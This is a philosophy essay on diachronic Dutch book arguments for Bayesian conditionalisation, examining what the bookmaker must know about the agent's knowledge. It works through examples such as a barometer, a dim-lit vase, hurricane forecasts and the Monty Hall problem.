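# Dutch book arguments for conditionalisation in agents with self-knowledge

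## The Dutch book argument for conditionalisation

Conditionalisation is the standard rule in Bayesian epistemology for changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. Bayesian epistemologists measure degrees of belief, or credences, on the probability scale from 0 to 1. An agent who follows the rule and learns a proposition E, and nothing else, sets its credence in any hypothesis H to the credence it previously had in H on the supposition that E is true. Statisticians, economists and roboticists use the rule routinely, and philosophers have tried in several ways to explain why a rational agent should follow it.

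One much-discussed argument for conditionalisation appeals to gambling losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when a bookmaker offers it, that together lose the agent money in every case. The diachronic Dutch book argument ("diachronic" because the bets come at more than one time) starts from the theorem that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent who plans to update in any way other than conditionalisation. Defenders of the argument conclude that a rational agent conditionalises. But some of the theorem's conditions concern what the agent knows and what a bookmaker could work out about that knowledge. These conditions need more care when the agent can think about its own knowledge.

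### Credences as betting prices

*Conditionalization and Total Knowledge* (Ian Pratt-Hartmann, 2008) defines an agent's credence in a proposition φ, written p(φ), as the price in pounds that the agent would consider fair for a ticket worth £1 if φ turns out true and nothing otherwise. A fair price is one at which the agent is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. For example, an agent with credence 0.5 in rain this evening will pay 50p for a ticket on rain, and will just as readily sell one for 50p. This is an idealisation, since it assumes that the agent values every pound equally, is neutral towards risk, and has a definite price for every proposition in its language.

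Such prices have to obey the axioms of probability, or a bookmaker can guarantee that the agent loses money before any evidence arrives. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in each of two outcomes that cannot both happen, but credence 0.7 that one of them will happen. It will buy a ticket on "one or the other" for 70p and sell a ticket on each outcome for 30p. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the agent loses 10p. As Rescorla recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the axioms is vulnerable to a Dutch book of this sort. The agent can make all the bets in these books at once, so the result does not constrain how credences should change.

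To cover changes in credence, the argument needs a conditional bet. Let φ be the proposition that it rains this evening and ψ the proposition that the barometer has fallen by noon. A bet of £1 on φ conditional on ψ is a ticket that pays £1 if the barometer falls and it rains, pays nothing if the barometer falls and it stays dry, and refunds its price if the barometer does not fall. The agent's conditional credence in φ given ψ, written p(φ|ψ), is the price it considers fair for this ticket.

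That price is not free to take any value. In the introduction to Lewis's *Why conditionalize?* (1999), David Lewis points out that a conditional bet has the same outcome, come what may, as a certain pair of ordinary bets. Let c be the price of the conditional ticket. Someone who buys a £1 ticket on "φ and ψ", and also a ticket worth £c on "not ψ", ends up with exactly what the conditional ticket would have paid: £1 if both propositions are true, nothing if ψ is true and φ false, and £c back if ψ is false. The pair costs p(φ ∧ ψ) + c(1 − p(ψ)). An agent that charged one price for the conditional ticket and another for the pair would be selling the same goods at two prices, so c has to equal the cost of the pair, and a line of algebra gives

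p(φ|ψ) = p(φ ∧ ψ) / p(ψ),

provided that p(ψ) is greater than zero. If the agent has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall and credence 0.4 that it will both fall and be followed by rain, then its conditional credence in rain is 0.8. (The pair in this case consists of a 40p ticket on "φ and ψ" and a ticket worth 80p on "not ψ", which also costs 40p.)

So far we have discussed only the agent's credences in the morning. Conditionalisation also concerns the credences it plans to have at noon. Let q(φ) be the credence in φ that the agent plans to have once it has learned ψ. Conditionalisation requires that q(φ) = p(φ|ψ). The definition of a conditional bet doesn't guarantee this equality, because p(φ|ψ) is a price the agent quotes in the morning and q(φ) is a price it will quote at noon. The Dutch book argument is meant to give the agent a reason to make them equal.

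Lewis wrote the argument down in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was already well known, but he could not find it in print and had to reconstruct it himself. Paul Teller published it first, with Lewis's permission, in *Conditionalization and observation* (1973), which describes the argument as entirely Lewis's. Lewis published his own text only in 1999. He did so because Teller's article seemed to leave some readers wondering why the argument calls for conditionalising on the whole of the new evidence, no more and no less, and he had addressed that question in the handout.

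### Building the book

Pratt-Hartmann's version of the construction uses three bets. As above, p(ψ) = 0.5 and p(φ|ψ) = 0.8. Suppose the agent plans to have credence 0.6 in rain if it reads the barometer at noon and finds that it has fallen, whereas a conditionaliser would plan to have credence 0.8. The bookmaker proceeds as follows.

In the morning the bookmaker sells the agent a £1 bet on rain, conditional on the barometer falling, for 80p, which is the agent's fair price. She also sells the agent a side bet that pays 20p if the barometer falls. The agent's credence that it will fall is 0.5, so it pays 10p for this bet. At noon they both look at the barometer. If it has not fallen, the bookmaker does nothing more. If it has fallen, she offers to buy an ordinary £1 bet on rain from the agent, whose credence in rain is now 0.6, and the agent sells it for 60p.

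| What happens | Conditional bet | Side bet | Noon sale | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer does not fall | £0.00 | −£0.10 | no sale | −£0.10 |
| Barometer falls, rain | +£0.20 | +£0.10 | −£0.40 | −£0.10 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | −£0.80 | +£0.10 | +£0.60 | −£0.10 |

The agent loses 10p in every row. In the lower two, where the barometer falls, it has in effect bought a bet on rain for 80p and sold the same bet back for 60p. It pays out on one bet whatever it collects on the other, so it is 20p worse off whether or not it rains. The side bet returns 10p of this loss if the barometer falls and loses 10p if it doesn't. Without the side bet, the agent would break even in the top row, and the bookmaker would have only a weak Dutch book, a set of acceptable bets that loses in some cases and gains in none.

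The size of the side bet has some slack in it. Let the ticket on ψ be worth £a. If ψ is false, the agent loses the a·p(ψ) that it paid. If ψ is true, it gains a(1 − p(ψ)) on the side bet and loses p(φ|ψ) − q(φ) on the round trip in φ. For the total to be negative in both cases, a has to be positive and small enough that

a(1 − p(ψ)) < p(φ|ψ) − q(φ).

With the barometer numbers, the inequality becomes 0.5a < 0.2, so any side bet worth less than 40p works. A ticket worth 10p costs the agent 5p if the barometer stays up and 15p if it falls, while a ticket worth 30p costs 15p if it stays up and 5p if it falls. If a equals the gap between the two prices, here 20p, the agent loses the gap multiplied by p(ψ) whether or not the barometer falls. A positive a that satisfies the inequality exists whenever q(φ) is below p(φ|ψ).

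If the planned credence is too high instead of too low, the bookmaker reverses the bets on φ. Suppose that the agent plans on credence 0.9. In the morning the bookmaker buys the conditional bet from the agent for 80p, and if the barometer falls she sells the agent a bet on rain for 90p. The agent then loses 10p on these two bets. The bookmaker doesn't reverse the side bet on ψ, because the agent must still lose something if the conditional bet lapses. The agent pays 5p for a ticket that pays 10p if the barometer falls, and so loses 5p overall in every case.

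In Lewis and Teller's version of this book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes it, the bookmaker replaces the conditional bet with an equivalent pair of ordinary bets. The agent now buys three bets in the morning, for 40p, 40p and 10p. If the barometer does not fall, it gets back 80p. If the barometer falls, it gets 20p from the side bet and 60p from selling a bet at noon, which also comes to 80p.

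The agent considers each of these bets merely fair, so it could decline them. Skyrms (1993) notes in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* that the bookmaker can make the bets favourable by adding a small premium to each, as long as the premiums total less than her guaranteed profit. If she adds a penny to each bet in the three-bet version, the agent wants all of them and still ends up 7p or 8p poorer.

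Skyrms also stresses that the Dutch book is made against a strategy, which he defines as today's prices together with a rule that assigns new prices to each observation the agent might make. Suppose a person has credence 0.8 in rain given a fallen barometer but, with no prior policy, ends up with credence 0.6 after seeing it fall. That person is not thereby open to a Dutch book. The bookmaker must choose the first bets before the agent updates, and to choose them she needs to know in which direction the agent will err, which she can't know if the agent will pick its new credence on a whim. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Bas van Fraassen with this limitation: the argument counts against a commitment to update in some way other than conditionalisation, but not against an agent with no commitment.

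An agent able to follow the table above could also foresee the loss and decline the morning bets. Patrick Maher raised that objection in 1992, and Skyrms answered it by calculating what declining is worth. The bookmaker can still come back at noon. If the barometer has fallen, she offers 60p for a ticket on rain, and the agent sells, because 60p is by then its fair price. The ticket is worth 80p by the agent's morning credences, so the sale loses 20p on average, and it has a 0.5 chance of taking place. Declining in the morning therefore has an expected cost of 10p, the same loss the agent hoped to avoid. (With premiums on each bet, declining is worse than accepting, since the agent forgoes the morning premiums.) The bookmaker has reason to make the noon offer, because if she started the day with the agent's credences and conditionalises herself, she expects to make 20p on the purchase whether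 or not the agent took the morning bets. Declining those bets doesn't prevent the loss, because it leaves in place the plan for noon that causes it.

### Why conditionalisers are safe

Showing that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent who violates conditionalisation does not support the rule if agents who follow it are equally vulnerable. The argument therefore also needs a converse theorem, that no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent who conditionalises. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's prices at a single time obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Brian Skyrms proved the converse theorem for updating in 1987.

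Skyrms's proof reduces betting at two times to betting at one. Suppose the agent plans to have credence 0.8 in rain after seeing the barometer fall, as conditionalisation requires. Any noon bet on rain will then cost 80p. But the bookmaker could have made the same bet in the morning, also for 80p, as a conditional bet that lapses in exactly the cases where she would have made no noon offer. The same is true of any other noon bet, so whatever she can achieve by betting at both times, she can achieve by betting in the morning alone. By the earlier theorem, she cannot guarantee the agent a loss that way. Expected values show this directly. Each bet at a fair price has an expected value of zero by the agent's own credences, so any package of them does too, whereas a package that lost in every case would have a negative expected value. In the barometer example, the round trip in φ now costs the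 agent nothing, and only the side bet remains, on which the agent wins or loses 10p.

Both theorems assume something about what the agent might learn. Gallow's name for the set of propositions any one of which might turn out to be the agent's total evidence, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, is a learning scenario, where the total evidence is the strongest proposition that the agent learns. In the barometer case the learning scenario contains two propositions, that the barometer has fallen and that it has not. They form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every possible case. Lewis's book depends on this. When the agent does not learn ψ, ψ has to be false, so that the conditional bet lapses; and when ψ is true, the agent has to learn it, so that the noon sale can go ahead. (If the possible pieces of evidence overlap, Gallow shows, a bookmaker can make a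 book against conditionalisers themselves.)

Within such a scenario, the two theorems together establish conditionalisation as the only update rule that avoids a diachronic Dutch book, as Rescorla puts it in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*. Gallow sets out the philosophical argument based on them. When the learning scenario is a partition, every policy for revising beliefs other than conditionalisation is open to a Dutch book, and conditionalisation is not. Ideally rational agents have some policy for revising beliefs, and they are not open to Dutch books. Hence, they conditionalise in learning scenarios that form a partition. The argument is valid, but its conclusion must keep the restriction to partitions, which many writers have dropped. Critics dispute the premise that ideally rational agents are never open to a sure loss.

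Two other restrictions in the original theorems can be removed. Lewis assumed that whatever the agent learns is true. Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* proves a version that allows the agent to become certain of something false, say by misreading the barometer. Lewis and Skyrms also required the agent to have a credence above zero in the evidence before learning it, which excludes an agent who learns the exact value of a continuous quantity such as air pressure. Rescorla's *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (2023) covers false evidence and zero-credence evidence together, using Andrey Kolmogorov's more general theory of conditional probability. The assumption that the possible evidence divides into non-overlapping alternatives has been harder to remove.

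### What the bookmaker may know

Sure losses are easy to find after the fact. Gallow gives the example of an agent with credence 0.6 in some proposition, who buys a $1 bet on it for $0.60. Evidence then lowers its credence to 0.4. Its credence in the negation is now 0.6, so it buys a $1 bet on the negation for another $0.60. It has spent $1.20, and exactly one of the bets will pay $1, so it loses $0.20 whether or not the proposition is true. If this counted as a Dutch book, no rational agent could let its credence fall from 0.6 to 0.4, whatever it found out.

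The flaw is that a bookmaker could not have guaranteed the loss without knowing beforehand which way the evidence would point. Suppose that the agent's evidence was equally likely to lower its credence to 0.4 or raise it to 0.8 (the average is 0.6, as it should be for a conditionaliser). A bookmaker who had decided in advance to sell both bets would have gained $0.20 if the credence fell. If it rose, she would have sold the bet on the negation for only $0.20, collected $0.80 in all, and paid out $1. A more cautious bookmaker could hold back the second bet if the credence rose, but she would still lose money on the first if the proposition was true. Both strategies therefore risk a loss. A bookmaker with advance knowledge of the evidence could avoid that risk, but losing to a better-informed opponent does not show that anything is wrong with the agent's credences.

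So the argument has to restrict the bookmaker. On Gallow's formulation, she knows no more than the agent does. She knows the agent's present prices, its updating rule, and which propositions might turn out to be its total evidence, but in the morning she does not know which of them it will learn. Her strategy has to specify in advance what she will offer in each case, and it counts only if it never costs her money in any of them. The barometer book meets this standard. She can sell the two morning bets without knowing whether the barometer will fall or whether it will rain, because she profits in every row of the table. She exploits a disagreement between two of the agent's own prices, both of which the agent could have written down that morning.

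### Two assumptions about knowledge

A bookmaker under this restriction must still make the right offer at noon. In the example, she offers 60p for a ticket on rain because, with the barometer down, she infers from the truth of ψ that the agent's credence in rain is now 0.6. Pratt-Hartmann observes that the argument works only if such an inference is possible, because the bookmaker has to know what the agent's credences will actually be if ψ turns out true. He traces this requirement to two assumptions, which he labels A1 and A2.

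- A1: the agent's credences at any time are a function of what propositions in its language it has come to know by that time.
- A2: at any time there is a true proposition ψ in the agent's language whose truth determines, for the bookmaker, what the agent will have come to know by that time.

A1 uses "function" in the mathematical sense, so the same body of knowledge always goes with the same credences, and nothing else (a mood, a knock on the head, the order in which the facts arrived) makes any difference. Together, the assumptions let the bookmaker work out the agent's prices from facts about the world. By A2, she can infer what the agent knows from the truth of ψ. By A1, that knowledge fixes the agent's credences, which are its prices.

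A2 looks harmless in the barometer case only because we stipulated that the agent will certainly read the barometer at noon and will learn nothing else. Suppose instead that the agent sometimes forgets to look, and that today the barometer falls while the agent and the bookmaker are both out. The bookmaker, who is not allowed to know more than the agent, cannot make her noon offer. That evening it rains, and the agent wins 20p on its conditional bet and 10p on its side bet, a total gain of 30p. The book has failed, although the agent's plan for what to do on learning ψ has not changed. Looking at the barometer by herself would not have helped the bookmaker, because she would have had information that the agent lacked, and she still could not have inferred from ψ whether the agent valued rain at 0.6.

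She can repair the book by making the morning bets depend on whether the agent *has learned* that the barometer has fallen. The conditional bet is then called off whenever the agent forgets to look, and the noon sale takes place in exactly the cases where the conditional bet stands. But the agent now loses money if its noon credence in rain departs from its morning credence in rain given that it has learned of the fall, and for some agents that differs from their credence in rain given the fall itself. To price the new bets, the agent also has to understand a proposition about its own state of knowledge, so its language has to be able to express one.

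Even that proposition may be too weak for A2. An agent that has learned of the barometer's fall may also have heard the forecast on the radio, and its credence in rain at noon will depend on whether it has. Pratt-Hartmann remarks that propositions about what an agent knows imply very little about what it does not know. The bookmaker needs a proposition that specifies both, such as "the agent has learned that the barometer has fallen, and that is all it has learned". Philosophers who recommend conditionalising on one's total knowledge have this sort of completeness in mind. But Pratt-Hartmann complained in an earlier paper, *Total Knowledge* (2000), that logicians had paid little attention to what follows from assuming that such a proposition exists.

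An agent whose language describes only barometers and weather has no sentence of the required kind. Gallow makes a similar point with a different argument. If an agent's language cannot express "the agent learns that e", the possibilities the agent distinguishes may not settle what it learns. In that case, the agent is never in a learning scenario, so the Dutch book theorem does not apply to it.

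## Checking that the agent's knowledge settles its credences

A bookmaker who knows exactly what an agent has learned can predict its prices only if the agent's knowledge fixes its credences. Pratt-Hartmann's assumption A1 is that it does. This assumption can fail in several ways. Evidence may shift the agent's credences without making it certain of anything, or the agent may have no definite rule for responding to evidence. It may forget what it learned, or fail to work out what follows from it. It may also become certain of something false, which isn't knowledge but affects its prices just as knowledge would. These failures range from barely weakening the Dutch book argument to undermining most of it.

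### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Pratt-Hartmann describes A1 as the view that evidence arrives as *Protokollsätze*, observation reports that the agent can be certain are true. He concedes that many writers reject this view for human beings. Richard Jeffrey was a leading critic. Someone who glimpses a coloured object in poor light may become nearly sure that it is green, yet be unable to name any proposition that the glimpse made certain.

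Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be a partition, p the agent's old credences and q its new ones. If experience directly changes the agent's credences in the members of the partition, its new credence in any other proposition H should be

q(H) = p(H|E₁)q(E₁) + … + p(H|Eₙ)q(Eₙ).

Jeffrey's rule reduces to ordinary conditionalisation when one member of the partition gets credence 1. We can apply figures from Rescorla's *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* (2019) to a vase in a dim room. The agent starts with credence 1/4 that the vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is some other colour. H is the proposition that the vase is green and that a fair coin, tossed out of sight, has landed heads. The agent's credence in H is therefore 1/2 given green and 0 given any other colour. A glimpse then raises its credence in green to 99/100 and leaves 1/100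 for blue. By Jeffrey's rule, its credence in H becomes 1/2 × 99/100, or 99/200.

After the glimpse, the strongest proposition the agent is certain of is that the vase is blue or green. If it conditionalised on that proposition, its credence in H would be only 1/4 and its credence in green would be 1/2, which contradicts what it has just seen. But 1/4 is the right credence for a second agent who has not seen the vase and has only heard from a reliable friend that it is blue or green. The two agents are certain of the same things about the vase but have different credences in H, so A1 fails. To fix this, Rescorla restricts conditionalisation to cases where the new certainty causes all the other changes in credence. That excludes the glimpse, where something other than the new certainty causes the shift in credence from blue to green.

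A bookmaker can still make a book against an agent who violates Jeffrey's rule, as Skyrms showed in 1987. In his setting, which *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* also discusses, an oracle later reveals which member of the partition is true. In our example, the oracle can be someone who switches on the light. Jeffrey's rule changes the agent's credences in the colours but not its conditional credences given each colour, so after the glimpse the agent should still have credence 0.5 in heads given green. Suppose it will have 0.3 instead. Before the glimpse, the bookmaker sells the agent a £1 bet on heads, conditional on green, for 50p. She also sells it a ticket for 5p that pays 20p if the vase is green. After the glimpse, she buys the conditional bet back for 30p. If the light shows that the vase is not green, both conditional bets lapse and the agent loses the 5p it paid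 for the ticket. If the vase is green, the agent loses 20p on the conditional bets and makes 15p on the ticket, for a net loss of 5p.

The bookmaker needed to know only that the agent's conditional price would drop, not how green the vase would look. She could know this only because the glimpse was bound to be uninformative about the coin. If the agent might also see the coin, it has good reason to change its conditional price, and she can't say in advance in which direction. As long as the glimpse is bound to be uninformative about the coin, an agent whose evidence is never certain still has to keep its conditional credences fixed, but the book no longer determines what its new credences in the colours should be.

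### Agents with no rule, or a random one

Van Fraassen pointed out that the Dutch book does not apply to an agent with no plan for updating. In *Against Conditionalization* (1990), Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos used this point to object that rationality does not require an agent to commit to an update rule in advance, and that an argument about committed agents therefore does not show how others should update.

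Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, agrees that the step from plans to actual updating needs extra premises, and describes three ways to supply them. We could hold that a rational agent must plan for each piece of evidence it might receive, and must then carry out its plan. (Van Fraassen denies the first requirement, and Pettigrew has elsewhere denied the second.) We could instead appeal to dispositions, because an agent that updates in some way was presumably disposed to update that way. Or we could require every update to be one that some permissible plan or disposition would have produced, whether or not the agent had one. The appeal to dispositions seems the most promising for an artificial agent. A program need not endorse any plan, but its code disposes it to respond to each input in a particular way, and a bookmaker who can read the code can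 predict the response.

All three routes also assume that the plan or disposition allows exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew calls this assumption Deterministic Updating and gives an example in which it fails. A meteorologist knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns, only the first two of which are in Florida. A friend is about to tell her whether it hit Florida, and her rule permits two responses to each answer.

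| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Florida, first response | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Florida, second response | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsewhere, first response | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Elsewhere, second response | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Conditionalisation would require credences of 75% and 25% after either answer, which her rule never permits. Yet no bookmaker can make even a weak Dutch book against her. Her original credences are an average of the four possible later ones, weighted 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. Any bet she accepts later has an expected value of at least zero by her credences at that time. Because of the averaging, the later bets also have an expected value of at least zero by her original credences, as do the earlier bets. The same is therefore true of the whole package, whereas a package that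 always lost money would have a negative expected value.

Pettigrew shows that this escape is very general. If an agent's new credences assign credence 1 to the evidence they received, some rule permits those credences and is safe from Dutch books. So unless we assume Deterministic Updating, we can use the argument to fault an actual update only if the agent failed to become certain of what they learned.

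However, the meteorologist's escape from the argument depends on her having no credences about her own responses. Suppose she chooses between the permitted responses by tossing a fair coin, sees how it lands, and believes that the coin has nothing to do with the hurricane. If the answer is Florida and the coin lands heads, she adopts the 80% response. She then has credence 0.4 in "Florida and heads", and her credence in Panama City given that proposition is 0.75. Before the answer arrives, a bookmaker buys from her a £1 bet on Panama City, conditional on "Florida and heads", for 75p. The bookmaker also sells her a ticket for 2p that pays 5p if "Florida and heads" is true. If that proposition is true, the meteorologist's credence in Panama City rises to 0.8, and the bookmaker sells her a £1 bet on it for 80p. The meteorologist loses 2p in every case. The argument therefore applies again to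 an agent that can represent its own responses and regards the choice between them as irrelevant to the world.

For agents without such credences, Pettigrew considers whether an expected utility argument can support conditionalisation where the Dutch book argument can't. Suppose someone will offer the meteorologist a £1 ticket on Panama City for 78p after she has heard the answer. By her original credences the ticket is worth 75p if the answer is Florida, so a conditionaliser would decline it. With the coin-tossing rule she has a 40% chance of buying it, at an average loss of 3p, so the rule costs her 1.2p in expectation. Pettigrew proves that if we score a rule by averaging over the responses it permits, then by the agent's original credences no other rule has higher expected utility than conditionalising, and for some decisions conditionalising does strictly better. But if we instead score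 each response separately, and extend the agent's credences to its responses in whatever way suits the rule, the argument doesn't rule out the meteorologist's rule. Even with averaging, the argument establishes only an expected loss, not a sure one.

### Certainty in a falsehood

Rescorla points out that Lewis's book fails if the agent and the bookmaker can both misread the barometer. The agent plans to have credence 0.6 in rain after a fall, though its conditional credence is 0.8. If the barometer has fallen but both think it has not, the bookmaker makes no noon offer, and if it then rains, the agent wins 30p on its morning bets. Rescorla assumes that the bookmaker and the agent become certain of the same proposition, whether it is true or false, so that the bookmaker cannot profit from superior information.

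He fixes this by making the noon bet conditional as well. Whatever the bookmaker comes to believe at noon, she offers to pay the agent 60p for a £1 bet on rain, conditional on a fall. An agent that is certain of the fall considers this price fair, and one that is certain there was no fall expects the bet to lapse, so it doesn't object to the price either. The table compares the agent's total under the two books.

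| Barometer | What both believe | Weather | Lewis's book | Rescorla's book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | Either | −10p | −10p |
| Fell | Did not fall | Rain | +30p | −10p |
| Fell | Did not fall | Dry | −70p | −10p |
| Did not fall | Fell | Rain | −50p | −10p |
| Did not fall | Fell | Dry | +50p | −10p |
| Did not fall | Did not fall | Either | −10p | −10p |

In Rescorla's Dutch book, the two conditional bets are either both in force or both called off, depending on what the barometer did, not on what anyone believes about it. He also extends Skyrms's converse theorem to show that a conditionaliser whose credences obey the probability axioms is not vulnerable to any Dutch book of this kind.

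Pettigrew (2020) explains why the repair works in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*. If an agent's present credences are not a weighted average of the credences it might have later, there is some contract that it values more now than it will later, whatever happens in between. The bookmaker sells the agent this contract now and buys it back later for less. In the barometer case, one such contract pays the agent 30p if the barometer falls and it rains, costs it 70p if the barometer falls and it stays dry, and is void otherwise. The contract is worth 5p to the agent in the morning, but at noon it will be worth −10p if the agent is certain the barometer fell and nothing if it is certain the barometer didn't. So the agent will pay 4p for the contract in the morning and sell it back for 1p at noon.

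Conditionalisation follows from the weighted-average requirement if the propositions the agent might become certain of are mutually exclusive and each planned credence function q_j gives credence 1 to its own proposition E_j. All the other planned functions give E_j credence 0, so the weight on q_j must be p(E_j). By the same reasoning, p(H ∧ E_j) = p(E_j)q_j(H), and dividing by p(E_j) gives q_j(H) = p(H|E_j). The derivation works even if the agent could become certain of E_j when E_j is false. Pettigrew notes that the propositions need not cover every possibility.

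The division is undefined if p(E_j) is zero. Rescorla's 2025 paper on Kolmogorov's theory treats this case, using the example of a navigator who estimates her position from her distance to a landmark and may have measured the distance wrongly. Kolmogorov's theory requires that her planned credences, averaged over the possible distances, agree with her present ones. Rescorla proves that an update rule is safe from Dutch books if and only if it meets this requirement, even if the measurement may be false. But if any rule meets it, infinitely many do, and the agent has to pick one. The agent's present credences and new certainty therefore determine its new credences only together with the chosen rule, which the bookmaker must also know.

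Being safe from Dutch books does not protect an agent from the effects of its errors. Rescorla (2024) explains in *Bayesian defeat of certainties* that an agent certain of something remains certain of it after conditionalising on any proposition with positive credence. If a laboratory assistant misreports a measurement and the scientist conditionalises on the report, she cannot correct the error by conditionalising on later evidence that has positive credence. Jeffrey answered that agents should hardly ever become certain of empirical propositions. Rescorla prefers to keep conditionalisation and let the agent recover by conditionalising on propositions with credence zero, as Kolmogorov's theory allows.

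### Forgetting

A1 refers to what the agent *has come to know* by a given time, including anything it has since forgotten. A forgetful agent therefore violates A1. It may make the same discoveries on two mornings but have different credences at noon, because on one of them it has forgotten the barometer reading. Conditionalisation can't describe the effect of forgetting. If an agent is certain at ten o'clock that the barometer has fallen, but at noon has credence 0.5 that it fell, the agent has lost a certainty without learning anything. Rescorla says that his theorems do not cover memory loss, or even the threat of it.

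A bookmaker can still profit from an agent that is sure to forget the barometer reading. At ten o'clock she sells it a ticket for £1 that pays £1 if the barometer fell, and at noon she buys the ticket back for 50p. The agent loses 50p whether or not the barometer fell. The bookmaker doesn't need a better memory than the agent, since she can write down both offers at ten o'clock. It would be odd to blame the agent's reasoning at noon, because no update rule could recover the reading from what the agent still knows. The loss is due to forgetting, so the agent would do better to record the reading than to change its update rule.

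The argument for conditionalisation still applies over any period in which the agent keeps everything it knew at the start. Over longer periods, the agent can return to its original credences and conditionalise them on whatever it knows now. Its credences are then a function of its current knowledge, though not of everything it has ever learned. A bookmaker who can tell what the agent still remembers can predict its betting prices.

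### Consequences the agent has not worked out

The probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth. In Pratt-Hartmann's formal model, the agent likewise knows whatever is true in every state of the world compatible with its knowledge, so it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real agent meets these requirements, and two agents who have learned the same facts may have different credences because one has spent longer thinking about them.

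Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that some remote decimal digit of π is 7, and pays 10p for a £1 ticket on it. If the digit is in fact 3, the agent loses 10p in every logically possible case, so the bet is formally a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knew no more than the agent could not have known to sell that ticket. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed that we judge a person's credences against what is possible as far as that person knows, rather than what is logically possible. By that standard the agent might have won, so the bet is not a Dutch book.

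Rescorla makes the same point about necessary truths outside logic. Hesperus and Phosphorus, the evening star and the morning star, are both the planet Venus, and philosophers widely hold that this identity could not have been false. Someone with credence 0.2 in the identity will accept a bet that loses 80p if it holds and wins 20p if it does not. They can't possibly win, but they aren't irrational to accept, because as far as they can tell they might win.

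This defence doesn't cover an agent that charges 10p for a ticket on "the digit is 7" and 20p for a ticket on "it is not the case that the digit is not 7", because making a book against it requires no calculation beyond its own powers. So a book against an agent that isn't logically omniscient counts against it only if the agent could reasonably have seen the inconsistency. The existence of a book doesn't determine how much reasoning to expect of the agent.

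*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives one precise answer. It considers a program that sets daily prices for tickets on mathematical sentences while a separate process gradually publishes theorems. The program passes the paper's test if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computable pricing procedure passes. Its prices obey the probability axioms in the limit, but on any given day they may violate them, and a trader may make a finite profit. Passing the test is much weaker than immunity to Dutch books, and the test doesn't single out conditionalisation. The paper does prove that conditioning such a procedure's prices on an extra sentence consistent with its assumptions gives prices that also pass, with that sentence added to the assumptions. But the procedure also changes its prices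 from day to day as it computes, without observing anything, so to predict them a bookmaker would have to know how long it had been running as well as what it had learned.

### Agents with digitised inputs

Pratt-Hartmann thinks that artificial agents with digitised perceptual inputs are almost certain to satisfy A1. Such an agent receives its evidence as definite values, which propositions can describe. He considers the objection that millions of tiny observation reports about its own sensors would encumber the agent, and replies that computers routinely and successfully perform Bayesian inference of this kind.

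Digitised inputs deal with Jeffrey's objection. Even when a camera is in a dim room, each pixel has a definite value, and the program can conditionalise on those values rather than on a vague impression of green. Digitised inputs also make false certainties rarer, provided that the program conditionalises on "this pixel read 173" rather than "the vase is green", because it will seldom be wrong about the pixel unless its memory is faulty. It then needs prior credences that connect pixel values to vases. These may be hard to supply, but that is a problem with its priors, not with A1.

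A1's other requirements may still fail. Many robots estimate their position with a particle filter, which represents credences by a random sample of hypotheses, so two runs on identical sensor readings can end with different credences. A program with limited memory discards old readings. This is harmless if the program has already used them to update its credences, because those credences still depend on everything it has come to know. It matters, however, if a discarded reading later bears on a new question. A program that stops computing when its time runs out may have different credences on a fast machine than on a slow one.

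A designer can remove most of these difficulties by having the program treat its random numbers and step count as further inputs and store whatever it may need again. If the program is otherwise deterministic, its credences are then a function of its recorded inputs. But A1 requires them to be a function of propositions that the agent knows and can express in its own language. If a program's language describes only the room it is in, it cannot express its random numbers or step count, so two copies of the program may know the same propositions and still quote different prices. Pratt-Hartmann's claim is therefore too strong for artificial agents in general, because digitised inputs make A1 achievable but do not guarantee it.

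## Choosing the proposition to conditionalise on

An agent whose knowledge settles its credences can still lose money to a bookmaker if it conditionalises on the wrong proposition. When it learns E, it could conditionalise on E itself or on the proposition that it has learned E. The choice made no difference in the barometer example, because the agent was certain to read the barometer and so would learn of a fall exactly when there was one. The choice does matter in the Monty Hall problem.

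### The Monty Hall problem

A prize is behind one of three doors, a, b and c, and a contestant has credence 1/3 in each. He guesses door a. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other two doors that does not have the prize behind it. If the guess was right, the host picks between those two doors at random. Suppose the host opens door b. The contestant may now stay with door a or switch to door c.

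If he conditionalises on "the prize is not behind b" (¬b), his credences in a and c both become (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, so he sees no reason to switch. But contestants who always switch win whenever their first guess was wrong, which is two-thirds of the time.

Pratt-Hartmann gets the right answer by having the contestant conditionalise on K¬b, the proposition that he has come to know the prize is not behind b. The game can go in four ways.

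| Prize behind | Host opens | Credence beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1/6 |
| a | c | 1/6 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

K¬b is true only in the two rows where the host opens door b. Their combined credence is 1/2, and the row with the prize behind a has credence 1/6, so p(a|K¬b) = (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. The contestant's credence in c rises to 2/3, and he switches. Conditionalising on ¬b gives the wrong answer because ¬b is also true in the second row, where the host opens door c, even though the contestant has just seen him open b.

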